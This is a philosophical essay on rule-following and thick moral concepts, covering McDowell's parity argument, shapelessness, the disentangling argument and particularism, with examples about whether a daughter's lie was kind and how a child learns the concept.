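In Cavell's view, people mostly apply concepts in the same way because they share "routes of interest and feeling". They tend to find the same things funny, outrageous or alike. They recognise a rebuke or an act of forgiveness, and can tell an explanation from an appeal. Cavell calls all this a "whirl of organism", and takes it to be what Wittgenstein meant by forms of life. He writes that human speech, sanity and community depend on "nothing more, but nothing less, than this", and he finds the thought terrifying.

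McDowell describes the terror as a kind of vertigo. Someone adding up a bill feels as though she is running on rails. Then it occurs to her that only a shared tendency to find certain steps natural keeps her there. Arithmetic no longer seems objective to her, and she begins to think that people's reactions merely happen to coincide. To steady herself, she imagines a mechanism in her mind that can't go wrong unless it breaks down. She also imagines that the rails exist independently of anything people do, and that her mind only has to lock on to them. McDowell calls this "a consoling myth". The image comes from Wittgenstein, who wrote of rails "invisibly laid to infinity".

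People who doubt that morality is objective can feel this vertigo too. A man may deny that any moral outlook is objectively the right one, but he will still think there is a fact about whether he has passed a particular outlook on to his daughter. So he must think that her later judgements can either continue his examples in the same way or fail to.

McDowell's cure is to stop trying to judge such practices from outside. He argues that nobody can be wholeheartedly engaged in adding and also stand far enough back to ask whether adding is an illusion, though he admits that the cure isn't simple. But an astrologer absorbed in a horoscope can't doubt astrology at that moment either, and her absorption doesn't count in its favour. McDowell could answer that people can check her predictions by methods she accepts. That is a good answer, but it relies on the results of checking. The cure may calm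 someone who worries only that nothing lies beneath the shared responses, but it can't help someone who has a specific reason to distrust a practice.

### The parity argument

McDowell uses this account of arithmetic to defend judgements in hard cases. According to one horn of the dilemma, Ana must be under an illusion if she runs out of arguments and can only ask Ben "But don't you see?". McDowell replies with a parity argument, which puts her judgement on the same footing as one her critic accepts.

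1. When Ana's arguments run out, her verdict rests on her seeing the lie as like other kind acts. Other people share this response only in part.
2. Her critic says that a judgement that rests on nothing firmer can't be a genuine application of a concept in the same way as before.
3. The critic's model of a genuine application is a deduction. For example: add 2 each time; the last number was 1000; so the next is 1002.
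4. This deduction compels only people who share certain responses, such as the sense that going from 1000 to 1002 is doing the same as going from 998 to 1000. The pupil accepts the same words as premises and writes 1004.
5. So the deduction depends on shared response too, though less obviously.
6. The critic accepts that the deduction is a genuine application of a concept.
7. So dependence on shared response can't by itself disqualify a judgement, and the critic needs another reason to dismiss Ana's.

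McDowell denies that the deduction works like a machine whose output would be the same regardless of what people saw as similar, though he doesn't deny that it is a proof, or that someone who follows it arrives at 1002 for a good reason.

A critic could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the sixth premise and treating arithmetic as an illusion too. Few critics would want to do that, and one who did would no longer have an objection specific to ethics.

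### If mathematics has no hard cases

McDowell raises the most obvious difficulty himself, in a footnote. Appeals to shared response sometimes fail in ethics, which shows that people only partly share the response, "whereas there are no hard cases in mathematics". He agrees that the absence of hard cases is a significant fact about mathematics, but denies that it shows mathematics to be independent of shared response.

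He may be conceding too much. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, reject some proofs that most mathematicians accept. For example, most mathematicians accept that a certain number exists if a contradiction would follow from its not existing, but intuitionists want a method for finding the number. Mathematicians have argued for more than a century about which methods of proof to allow. Neither side doubts that 1002 comes after 1000 when adding 2, though, and in that respect arithmetic is still very different from kindness.

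The critic can therefore revise the second premise. Perhaps a judgement can rest on shared response, but only if practically everybody shares it. Nobody meets Wittgenstein's pupil in real life, whereas Ben is Ana's friend and disagrees with her. The parity argument doesn't refute this objection, because it shows only that dependence on shared response is not a defect in itself.

Wittgenstein denied that agreement makes an answer correct, though the critic might appeal to that idea to explain why it matters so much how many people share the response. When an imagined opponent accuses Wittgenstein of letting human agreement decide what is true, he replies that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. A whole class can get a sum wrong. If agreement isn't what makes 1002 correct, then Ben's disagreement doesn't prevent Ana from being correct about the lie.

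A better argument for the critic is that without enough agreement there is no single rule for anyone to be right about. If a third of all pupils wrote 1004 and nobody could talk them out of it, their teachers would probably decide that "add 2" had two meanings. Perhaps *kind* also has two meanings, one for Ana and one for Ben.

There is some evidence that it doesn't. The two groups of pupils would have nothing to say to each other after 1000, but Ana and Ben have plenty to discuss. They also agree about other cases, such as the husband who burned his wife's letters, so they seem to be arguing about the same thing. This is weaker evidence that there is a correct answer about the lie, because people might agree enough to share a concept and still leave some cases open, as Hart thought the makers of the park rule had done with the toy car.

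So McDowell's concession leaves Ana's judgement on a par with a deduction, but it limits what he can infer from that. He has shown that a judgement can depend on shared response and still be correct, but not that a partly shared response is enough for the question about the lie to have a correct answer.

### Do shared responses determine what is correct?

*Rule-Following without Reasons* (Wright 2007) describes an apparent dilemma about rules. If the correct answer depends on what other speakers would say, correctness looks like conformity, and it is hard to see how a judgement could be true whatever anybody says. If the correct answer is independent of what people would say, it is hard to explain what fixes it or how anyone finds it out. Crispin Wright had earlier proposed a third option for some judgements, on which they are correct if they match what competent people would judge under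 the best conditions. In the 2007 paper he argues that the dilemma itself rests on a mistake, a view he attributes to Wittgenstein.

He begins with a rule that people do follow for reasons. A chess player may castle if she hasn't yet moved her king or the rook, the squares between them are empty, and no enemy piece attacks the king or those squares. She sees that her position meets these conditions and concludes that she may castle. A rule for the word "red" would have to take the same form: if a thing is such-and-such, one may call it red. But only "red" can replace "such-and-such", so only someone who already had the concept could use the rule.

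Wright concludes that in such basic cases people follow rules without reasons, which is how he understands Wittgenstein's remark that he obeys a rule "blindly". Someone who calls a tomato red is still rational, because she will accept correction and can use her judgement as a reason for others. But Wright thinks she is "not really guided by" anything. Even the chess player relies on basic judgements, such as that a square is empty. On this account, rules can exist only where people are disposed to judge alike, but their agreement doesn't determine what a rule requires in a particular case.

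*Kind* seems to fall between *castling* and *red*. Ana can give reasons for calling the lie kind, but she couldn't turn them into a formula that settled the matter. If Wright is correct, she can judge rationally without one, but she can't claim that her concept guided her to the verdict in the way the rules of chess guide a player.

McDowell thinks that even basic judgements have reasons. In *Mind and World* (1994), he argues that experience already involves concepts, so the way a tomato looks can be a reason for judging that it is red. Wright thinks that anyone who believes experience supplies reasons in basic cases has to say something like this. But he has doubts about it, because it seems to exclude the experience of infants and animals, and may require concepts to apply themselves to things before anybody makes a judgement.

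Dodd raises a different objection to McDowell's paper *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984). McDowell wanted a middle position, on which human practices help to determine what a rule requires but people can't decide each case as they like. He wrote that people are "involved" even in the fact that diamonds are hard. Dodd objects that the hardness of diamonds has nothing to do with us. He thinks McDowell shared his opponents' assumption that something outside a rule must determine what it requires. Some of them chose people's reactions and others chose reality itself, while McDowell tried to find something in between.

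Dodd himself holds that the rule determines what it requires, because a rule is just a pattern of correct use. Human responses settle which rules people follow. If everyone had been like Wittgenstein's pupil, the words "add 2" would have expressed a different rule, but 1000 and 2 would still have made 1002.

McDowell would probably accept much of this, since he later called his 1984 paper "too hospitable" to readings on which Wittgenstein was trying to explain how meaning is possible. Dodd thinks the later work still misses the point, because it explains how people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, but not why they are wrong to look for something else that determines what the rule requires. Wright had already objected to answers like Dodd's by asking how anyone could create something that contains instructions for situations nobody has thought of. Dodd replies that this is simply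 what rules are, and that it needs no further explanation. That reply is unlikely to satisfy anyone who shares Wright's puzzlement, but Dodd is surely right that human habits don't make diamonds hard.

The parity argument can survive this objection because it requires only the claim that people must share certain responses to follow the same rule, which Dodd accepts. Still, Ana's critic can use his distinction to state the worry about Ben more clearly. If Ana and Ben have a single concept of kindness, it may already determine whether the lie was kind, whatever either of them feels about it. But their responses help to settle which concept they have, and here their responses differ.

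### What follows for ethics

Gerald Lang argued in 2001 that Wittgenstein's points about rules make no difference to debates in metaethics. One of his targets was McDowell's argument against non-cognitivists who divide a concept such as *kind* into a description and an attitude. McDowell says that if they were right, an outsider could learn which acts people call kind without understanding why anyone admires them. Lang denies that this follows, because a concept might have two such parts even if outsiders couldn't predict how people would apply it.

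Croom replies that Lang has misunderstood McDowell, who means only that an outsider could in principle master the use of the word from the description alone. Croom also considers McDowell's attack on the idea of a mental mechanism central, and complains that Lang barely discusses it. This may be fair, but Lang could reject the weaker claim about outsiders too, and Croom's reply doesn't show that the facts about rules favour either side.

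Lang's broader conclusion is partly right. If *kind*, *red* and *plus* all depend on shared responses, that dependence can't show whether a judgement about kindness is a belief or an attitude. A non-cognitivist can accept everything McDowell says about the pupil and still think, for other reasons, that Ana is expressing approval of the lie. One such reason is that moral judgements seem to move people to act in a way that beliefs on their own do not. But the parity argument, if it works, does affect people who reject the idea of moral truth simply because moral judgements depend on how human beings respond. They have to give up that reason or apply it to sums as well.

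The argument therefore removes one objection to the idea that Ana could be correct, but it gives her no evidence that she is. Ben can use the same argument to defend his own verdict, and if they share a concept, they can't both be right. McDowell thinks his view should make people humbler about their moral judgements, since ethical matters are very hard to see clearly and selfish fantasies distort how people see them. Ana might ask whether she calls the lie kind because she would have found lying easier than telling the truth. Ben might ask whether he would value honesty so highly if he had been the one breaking the news.

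## Can an evaluative concept be captured in non-evaluative terms?

Ana's attempts to define *kind* failed because they used words such as *harm* and *right*, which brought back her disagreement with Ben. A formula with no evaluative words would avoid that. Hare thought that thick concepts contain such a formula. On his view, *kind* has a descriptive meaning, which determines which acts the word applies to, and people also use the word to express approval of those acts.

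This is a two-component analysis, and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard invented a word that fits it. In his example, a tribe called the Kumi call some acts *gopa*. As Croom relates it, the Kumi first observe that somebody has killed a member of another group in the face of danger, and conclude that the act is gopa. Then they conclude that they should all glory in it. The first step takes only observation, and the second adds an attitude. A visitor who hated killing could quickly learn exactly which acts are gopa, yet find all of them appalling. Croom takes the example to express Gibbard's own view of thick concepts, but Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, counts Gibbard among the non-cognitivists who reject the two-component analysis.

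If an evaluative concept is analysed as a description plus an attitude, the analysis must connect the two. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses the example of *tactful*. Suppose that T stands for whatever non-evaluative features tactful acts have. Under the analysis, a tactful act has to be good because it has T. Having T and being good isn't enough, since the act might be good only for some unrelated reason, such as raising money for a hospital.

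Hare had a good reason to say that a word like *kind* has a descriptive meaning. If it only expressed approval, it would be hard to see how anyone could misuse it. A descriptive meaning gives the word a rule of application, and people who want to understand one another have to keep applying it to the same sort of thing. A Kumi who called a picnic gopa would be making a mistake, however much he enjoyed picnics.

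Gibbard made up *gopa*, so he could give it whatever description he liked. Nobody made up *kind* in this way.

### An outsider who doesn't try to understand

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who observes it. If the two-component analysis were correct, the outsider could learn the description alone and use it to predict which new acts the community would admire, without trying to make sense of the admiration. McDowell doubts that this is always possible. Philosophers call this the disentangling argument, because it is meant to show that we cannot always separate the description from the evaluation.

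Blomberg names the outsider Theo. Suppose Theo spends years following Ana's friends and writing down what they call cruel. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes examples from the philosopher Margaret Little: a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, by making fun of someone who is easily hurt or by forgetting a friend when sending out party invitations, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Theo would find *kind* no easier. In an example from Simon Kirchin, it might be cruel to refuse a small child the chocolate she badly wants, but kind if the chocolate could rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to let her have it. Theo can add each of these to his notes, but the next case may depend on something he hasn't listed. He would do much better if he asked why people care about a child's feelings and her teeth.

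McDowell's argument doesn't require Theo to share the community's values. An atheist, for example, can learn to predict what believers will find blasphemous by imagining what it is like to hold something sacred. Williams also thought an observer could predict how a concept is applied without sharing the values behind it, but only by grasping the concept's point in imagination. Blomberg complains that nobody has clearly explained how grasping the point this way differs from accepting the evaluation.

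Croom supports McDowell with a counterexample to defining courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in quiet shows both, but he isn't courageous. This example proves very little, because the man isn't in any danger, and a defender of the analysis would add danger to the definition.

Hare himself thought the argument was weak. In *Sorting Out Ethics* (1997), he imagined being a hard-bitten person who could recognise the qualities that others call kind but didn't esteem them. He saw no difficulty in predicting that people would also call someone with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the qualities are purely descriptive, which is what he needs to show. Hare also needs the outsider to know which similarities count, but the daughter's lie resembles some acts that are plainly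 kind and others that plainly aren't.

Neither side has run the experiment, so both rely on competing intuitions about how Theo would do. Blomberg thinks Hare has more to prove, because Hare claims that every thick concept has a description Theo could learn, whereas McDowell needs only one concept without such a description.

### What shapelessness means

McDowell suggests that Theo would fail because the acts people call kind may have nothing in common for him to find, unless he looks at them as someone who understands kindness would. Blackburn named this idea shapelessness. A concept's shape is what all and only the things in its extension really have in common. An evaluative concept is shapeless if no real similarity that people could describe in non-evaluative terms unites its extension. Väyrynen adds that the extension includes possible cases as well as actual ones, and that the similarity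 need not be part of the word's meaning. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned by thinking about the word *water*. If someone made a similar discovery about kind acts, *kind* would have a shape.

The definition has to specify "real" similarity because one could always list the cases. Most philosophers accept that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other way, a principle called supervenience. If the daughter's lie was kind, an exactly similar lie in exactly similar circumstances would also be kind. So one can imagine a huge list that describes every possible act of kindness without evaluative words. McDowell replies that the items on it needn't form a group that anyone could recognise without the concept of kindness. A woman might list everything she would save from a fire, including some photographs, a chipped mug and her passport.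 The list would be complete, but a stranger could study it without learning whether to add something new she bought.

People who say that there is no formula for *kind* may mean any of these things:

- Nobody has found a formula in non-evaluative terms.
- Nobody could state one in terms that human beings are able to use.
- Nothing non-evaluative unites the cases, so there is nothing for a formula to state.

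Nobody has found a formula, but that is weak evidence that the concept has no non-evaluative shape. As Väyrynen points out, philosophers have also struggled to analyse *horse* and *red*. Or the pattern might be too complicated for people to state, in which case the concept would still have a shape. McDowell means that there may be no such pattern at all, and not just a gap in the language that someone could fill by coining a word.

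Ramírez Calle (2011), in *Between Non-Cognitivism and Realism in Ethics*, shows that McDowell conflates two claims. The first is that nobody without evaluative concerns would pick out these acts as a group. The second is that nobody could find a non-evaluative feature that the acts share, even after someone else had grouped them. Presents don't look alike, but once people have the concept of a present, they can say what makes something one. Similarly, perhaps only a community that cared about honesty would have thought to group together statements that the speaker believes to be false, but an outsider could still recognise the group once someone had described it to him. So even if Theo couldn't have worked out for himself which acts belong together, the acts may still have something non-evaluative in common.

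Roberts and Väyrynen disagree about much, but they agree that nobody has given a conclusive argument for shapelessness. McDowell himself tried only to remove a prejudice against it, by showing that it is compatible with supervenience.

### How much do hard cases need?

The argument about hard cases doesn't depend on shapelessness. It has to explain how Ana could be right about the lie even though she can't prove it to Ben. Suppose all kind acts do share a non-evaluative pattern, but it is too complicated for any human to state. *Kind* would then have a shape, but Ana still couldn't deduce her verdict from it.

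The argument needs the claim that people couldn't state a formula that would settle the case, not just that they haven't found one yet. If someone might find one next year and settle the matter with it, Ana and Ben would only lack information, like the two people arguing about whether a picture was in oils or tempera, and their case wouldn't be truly hard.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether a lie was kind, and a stranger gives them a formula with no evaluative words in it, which implies that it was. Ben will ask why he should believe the formula, since he and Ana can test it only against their own verdicts. If it were simple and matched every case they agree on, he should probably give its result some weight. But someone else could produce another formula that fitted those cases equally well and implied that the lie wasn't kind. Unless one formula was clearly better on other grounds,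 Ana and Ben would have to decide whether the lie was kind in order to choose between the formulas.

So the argument needs only the claim that nobody could both state a formula and show it was correct without first settling cases like this one. That could be true whether or not *kind* has a non-evaluative shape.

### Roberts on irreducibly thick concepts

Some philosophers go much further and hold that thick concepts are irreducibly thick, meaning that no analysis can divide them into a description and a thin evaluation such as *good*. They usually cite the disentangling argument, but Roberts shows that it defeats only the simplest two-component analysis, on which the description alone fixes the concept's extension. At least two other kinds of two-component analysis survive the argument.

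Blackburn gives an example of the first. Some people say "fat" in a sneering tone, but they may not sneer at Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. Being fat isn't enough to make them sneer at someone, and no manageable list of principles covers all the exceptions. Theo could know exactly who was fat and still not be able to predict whom these people would sneer at, even though the description and the contempt are plainly two different things.

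The other kind comes from Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, who leave the description partly unspecified. To call an act tactful, for them, might be to say that it is good because of some features to do with concern for people's feelings, without saying which features. Theo would know roughly where to look, but he would find it very hard to work out which features made an act good without making evaluations himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that the two parts of a thick concept may be separable even if no description applies to exactly the same things as the concept.

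According to Roberts, people who reject all of these analyses have to do more than accept that thick concepts are shapeless, because an analysis can treat the good-making features as shapeless too. These people also have to deny that calling an act tactful is a way of calling it good. On their view, calling it tactful is an evaluation in its own right, and whether the tact was good on a particular occasion is a further question.

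She also argues that they would be committed to holism, the view that a feature that makes one act tactful may make no difference in another, or may even make it tactless. A guest can be tactful by slipping away from a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to herself. Interrupting is usually rude, but interrupting someone who is about to make an embarrassing blunder may be tactful. The last commitment is particularism, which here means that there are no true and useful general principles about what an act must be like to be tactful.

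Väyrynen doubts that particularism follows from shapelessness. There might be many principles of the form "other things being equal, acts like this are kind", one about comforting the sick, another about sharing food and so on. Each could be true even if comforting the sick and sharing food had nothing non-evaluative in common.

Roberts also thinks that shapelessness threatens supervenience in its usual form, since two acts could share all their own non-evaluative features and yet differ in tact because their surroundings differed. She says that ruling this out would require counting the entire world as part of the circumstances. This seems too quick, because shapelessness concerns what different cases share and doesn't by itself imply that duplicates can differ. The woman's list of what to save from a fire may follow no pattern, but she could still treat any two things on it alike if they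 were exactly alike in themselves and in their history with her.

Ana doesn't need most of these commitments. She could accept Elstein and Hurka's kind of analysis and say that the lie was good because of something to do with her friend's concern for her father. She and Ben would then disagree about whether it was good in that way, and the analysis wouldn't settle the disagreement.

### Attitudes without a shape

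McDowell aimed his argument at non-cognitivism. Blomberg sets it out in four premises:

1. People genuinely apply at least some moral concepts, and don't merely give vent to feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, to apply a concept genuinely is to pick out a natural kind of thing, one that could have a place in a scientific account of the world.
3. If a concept picks out a kind like that, Theo could in principle learn its extension.
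4. Theo couldn't learn the extension of at least one of these moral concepts, even in principle.

Together, they imply that non-cognitivism is false, but non-cognitivists don't have to accept them all. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, who thought that moral words stand for mere "pseudo-concepts", would reject the first. Hare rejects the fourth.

In a reply published alongside McDowell's paper in 1981, Blackburn denied that people's attitudes must follow any non-evaluative pattern. People find all sorts of things funny, which may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. It doesn't follow that people perceive a special property of funniness. Approval can be shapeless in the same way. On this view, Theo fails with *kind* because he can't predict how Ana's friends will react, and he needn't be missing any fact about the acts themselves.

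McDowell challenges defenders of this view to explain how people could use *kind* consistently if it is true. If people's attitudes follow no pattern, it is hard to say how calling an act kind differs from "a kind of sounding off". Blackburn answers that people don't demand that everything they approve of be of the same sort, but "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently". If Ana approved of this lie and condemned another just like it, she would feel she had to find a difference or change her mind.

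This is a weak requirement, because there is always some difference. Ana could point out that one daughter lied on a Tuesday. Blackburn needs to explain why that doesn't count, and he will presumably appeal to further attitudes about which differences matter. McDowell isn't well placed to object, though, because he has no formula for which similarities matter either and relies on people's shared sense of them.

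Ramírez Calle raises a different problem. Amusement varies mainly in strength, so the words for it, such as *amusing* and *hilarious*, mark degrees of one reaction. But people approve of kind, brave and honest acts alike, so Ana can't choose between these words by her approval alone. If her other reactions don't guide her, the acts must. This is a fair objection to anyone who relies only on approval and disapproval. Blackburn can reply that the description helps determine which word applies, as it does with the sneering "fat", and that people feel different things about different virtues, such as gratitude for kindness and awe at courage. Blomberg notes that Blackburn in any case regards *cruel* and *courageous* as having a shape, and gives only *funny*, *gross* and *divine* as clear examples of words without one.

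Blomberg concludes that the disentangling argument is remarkably weak for one that philosophers cite so often. It gives some reason to doubt Hare's view. But even if no formula captures *kind*, the argument doesn't show whether Ana is detecting something about the lie or expressing an attitude towards it.

### Other words that outrun description

Shapelessness would matter less to ethics if plenty of ordinary words were shapeless too, and Väyrynen argues that they may be. He says a word outruns a description when nobody could use the description to apply the word correctly to new cases without already understanding the word. He thinks *painful* may outrun any description that doesn't already rely on the idea of pain. In his other main example, from biology, removing a gene may make no difference to how a bodily structure develops, because other genes can play the same role, whereas removing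 a particular group of cells may badly disrupt it. Biologists may therefore be unable to say what instances of a structure have in common without using words for structures, and those words aren't evaluative.

He concludes that if people can't say what cruel acts share without using the word *cruel*, this shows at most that cruelty isn't reducible to something else, not that it involves value. He therefore thinks this shapelessness can't refute non-cognitivism, just as the difficulty of describing pain in other words doesn't settle what the mind is.

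McDowell might welcome the comparison, since he thinks that even adding 2 depends on responses that nobody can fully spell out. Väyrynen considers this reply and says it requires a sweeping view that few other defenders of shapelessness would accept, on which such practices can be judged only by their own standards. The comparison is a problem for anyone who hoped to prove something special about ethics, but not for Ana. Her critic thought that a judgement without a formula behind it was suspect. If *painful* and the terms of biology have no such formula either, the critic has to suspect many respectable judgements.

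The standard for applying an evaluative word can also shift with context. What counts as generous for a pauper may not count as generous for a millionaire, just as a bumblebee and a redwood can both be old at very different ages. The things people call old in different conversations have little in common because the standard has shifted. Väyrynen argues that one should fix the context first and then look for a shape, and that many evaluative words turn out to have one. In a given conversation, *selfish* might apply to anyone who prefers some happiness for himself to ten more units of happiness for others. Theo could grasp that standard without understanding why people dislike selfishness.

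The argument is less convincing for words that combine several qualities. Väyrynen's example is *a good philosopher*. He thinks that once a hiring committee has decided how to weigh clarity, originality, rigour and carefulness, its members can easily judge new candidates. But *clarity* and *originality* are words of praise, so this hardly gives the concept a non-evaluative shape. *Kind* has the same problem, because one of its elements is respect for what a person can bear.

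Nothing has fixed the weights for Ana and Ben either. Väyrynen allows that some contexts set no standard, and that a word then has no definite extension. If Ana and Ben are in such a context, neither is right about the lie. He also allows that people can disagree about which standard is appropriate, and Ana and Ben would say they are doing that.

### Rules for a virtuous person

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell makes the narrower claim that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows about how to live. The claim doesn't depend on shapelessness, because a code of conduct can use evaluative words. "Be kind, unless it would be unjust" is a rule, even if nobody can define *kind* or *unjust* in non-evaluative terms.

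McDowell takes the claim from Aristotle, who says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that general statements about how to act hold only "for the most part". Aristotle observes that courage is good to have but has got some people killed. Such statements have exceptions that nobody has listed, but this doesn't show that nobody could list them. Doctors may know that a drug usually works and later discover exactly which patients it doesn't help. McDowell needs the stronger claim that new exceptions would keep turning up however carefully people revised their rules.

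Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, thinks McDowell hasn't established this. He gives the example of a driver who stops on her way home to help a stranger push his car out of the snow. Stopping would have been wrong if she had been taking a badly injured friend to hospital. The same benevolent concern could have moved her on both occasions, so explaining why she acts well requires explaining how she ranks her concerns. McDowell says that her conception of how to live explains this ranking, and that nobody can write that conception down as a set of principles.

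One of McDowell's reasons is that people would have to apply such principles mechanically, which no sensible adult does. Wallace calls this something of a caricature. Kant's followers don't think his principle can be applied mechanically. It may require someone to be helpful, but she still needs imagination and judgement to see what would be truly helpful in her situation. Wallace also mentions the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who explains moral reasoning as an attempt to act in ways that one could justify to others on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Principles like these limit how people may pursue their aims and don't have to describe an entire good life, so Wallace sees no general reason why people couldn't state them.

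He is right that principles needn't be mechanical, but his defence concedes that people need judgement to apply them. Ana and Ben could both accept Scanlon's principle, ask whether the daughter could have justified the lie to her father, and still disagree about whether he could reasonably have objected. So nobody can deduce a verdict on the lie from the principle alone.

Wallace also works out what McDowell could put in place of principles. Wallace rejects the idea that a virtuous person just sees what is right and can say nothing more, since one would expect the driver to explain why she stopped one evening and not the other. He suggests that the virtuous person resembles a wine connoisseur. There is no general rule for what makes a wine good, but a connoisseur can give reasons for thinking a particular wine is good.

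The comparison suits Ana, who can say a lot about why this particular lie was kind. But Wallace objects that people today disagree widely about what virtue requires, and if wine experts disagreed about most wines, people would doubt that they were detecting quality at all. McDowell could reply that connoisseurs of virtue need to agree only within smaller communities. Wallace answers that virtue would then be something for insiders, with no more claim on everybody else than a taste for twelve-tone music. He would rather keep looking for general principles, which would at least give people a common framework for their disagreements. Ana and Ben more or less have one already, since they accept the same considerations but weigh them differently.

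Principles can also have a more modest role, which W. D. Ross made famous in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A principle can identify something that always counts for or against an act without determining whether the act is right overall. Keeping a promise always counts in favour, for example, though saving a life may count for more. A virtuous person could know many such principles and state them all. For the lie, they might say that sparing a man fear counts in its favour and deceiving him counts against it, and Ana and Ben can agree on both.

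Holists object that even these principles have exceptions. Sparing a man fear may count for nothing if the fear would have sent him to a doctor in time to save his life. Ross's defenders can answer that it still counted for something, but the danger to his life outweighed it. It is hard to see how to settle this, but the outcome makes little difference to the lie, because people have to use judgement either way. They must judge which way a consideration counts in each case if the holists are right, and how much it counts even if Ross is right that they already know which way.

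So people may be able to codify much of virtue, perhaps including every consideration that bears on whether an act is kind. The surviving claim is that they can't codify the verdicts. Nobody can state a formula, and show it to be correct, that settles whether the daughter's lie was kind without someone judging how the considerations weigh in her case. No argument has proved this, and a successful formula would refute it. But it fits every attempt so far, and it is compatible with there being principles of kindness and even with *kind* having a hidden shape. If it is true, children who learn the word must pick up a way of weighing considerations that nobody can fully state for them, and some philosophers doubt that children could do this.

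## How can a learner go on to new cases without being given a formula?

Ana is teaching her six-year-old son, Leo, to be kind, but she has never given him a definition of kindness. She tells him to sit with a girl who is crying, and when he laughs at a boy who has fallen over, she stops him and says that the boy is embarrassed enough already. In a few years Leo will be judging acts she never mentioned, and she will usually agree with him.

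McDowell admits it is remarkable that a pupil can manage new cases without further advice after a teacher tells or shows them what to do in a few cases and talks a little about why. One might naturally suppose that Leo has worked out a formula for kindness from his mother's examples, even though he couldn't state it.

McDowell thinks a hidden formula would make Leo's success harder to understand. The original puzzle was how Leo gets from a few examples to the right verdicts on new cases. If he has a formula, the puzzle is how he got from those examples to a formula that his mother couldn't have told him and that happens to give the right verdicts. He would have to have guessed it, in what McDowell calls a "leap of divination". McDowell would rather say that teaching changes which similarities a child notices, which it can do because the child already shares a human nature and a way of life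 with his teachers. On this account, Leo doesn't have to guess. His mother mentions the boy's embarrassment, and Leo starts to notice when people are embarrassed.

The way children learn grammar suggests the leap may be less mysterious than McDowell thinks. Children learn their language from a limited number of sentences, and they can hear that a sentence is wrong long before they can state the rule it breaks. Many linguists think children are born ready to pick up some rules and not others. If human nature can steer Leo towards the right similarities, perhaps it could also steer him towards the right formula. McDowell says no appeal to human nature would remove the leap, but human nature might make the leap short.

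McDowell's position is easier to defend if he claims only that the formula is unnecessary. Any explanation of how Leo found the formula will have to mention the human nature and way of life he shares with his mother, and those might explain his verdicts without the formula. But McDowell doesn't say how they would, and reports only that this kind of teaching works, which nobody doubts.

### Does a learner need a pattern?

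Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that such teaching could work only if there were a pattern for the learner to pick up. Their opponents are particularists, who think that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. On the strongest defensible version of that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith take particularists to be committed to shapelessness. They write about *right*, but their argument applies to *kind* as well:

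1. Leo has come across only a finite number of kind acts.
2. He can still tell, of many acts he has never come across, whether they are kind.
3. If kind acts had nothing in common that set them apart from other acts, the ones he knew would give him no guidance about the rest.
4. So kind acts have something in common, which allows him to go from old cases to new ones.

Suppose a city council tosses a coin for every street and calls the street "blick" if the coin lands heads. A visitor could memorise two hundred blick streets and still have no idea whether the next one is blick. Someone who has learned the word *kind*, by contrast, can clearly apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that a pattern nobody could detect would be no more help to a learner than a coin toss, because the cases would still look random.

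A particularist could answer that kind acts have only their kindness in common. *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith* (López de Sa 2008) quotes the three critics' reply that particularists would then be guilty of "false advertising", because their exciting new thesis would just be G. E. Moore's view, from the start of the twentieth century, that moral properties are in a class of their own.

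This is a complaint about novelty, and a particularist who didn't mind agreeing with Moore could ignore it. It is harder to ignore how much people's verdicts depend on ordinary facts. In another of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's examples, someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. Then she hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and thinks it was right. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first view. Leo must likewise recognise kindness from ordinary facts, such as who was crying and what somebody did about it.

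A person can detect a pattern without being able to state it, as Hare's trappers do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern in kind acts may be enormously complex. A particularist could therefore accept their whole argument and still deny that anyone could write the pattern down. Ana can be right about a hard case whether or not kind acts share a hidden pattern.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, thinks that particularists needn't concede even this much. He borrows a challenge from the philosopher Jay Garfield. If the pattern is simple enough for a child to learn, it is odd that no philosopher has managed to state it. If it is too complex to state, Jackson, Pettit and Smith should explain how a child learns it. The example of the trappers suggests that learning a pattern and describing it are different skills, so the philosophers' failure may not be so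 odd. It is fair to ask for an explanation of how the child learns, but McDowell hasn't given one either.

Tsu also describes two ways people might learn a concept without finding anything common to all its instances. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. On her theory, they have learned the features of typical birds, some of which penguins lack. The philosopher John Horty thinks people learn defaults, which are generalisations that further information can defeat. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird expects Tweety to fly, until she hears that Tweety is a penguin. Leo might learn that comforting people is typically kind, or that it is kind unless something defeats the default.

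These are plausible accounts of how children learn, but they don't refute the argument. By "pattern", Jackson, Pettit and Smith mean only whatever lets someone go from old cases to new ones, so closeness to typical examples would count as a pattern. The accounts also help least where Ana and Ben disagree. A biologist can tell someone who is unsure that penguins are birds, but nobody has that authority over kindness. The daughter's lie resembles both a typical kind act, comforting someone who is afraid, and a typical unkind one, deceiving someone who trusts you.

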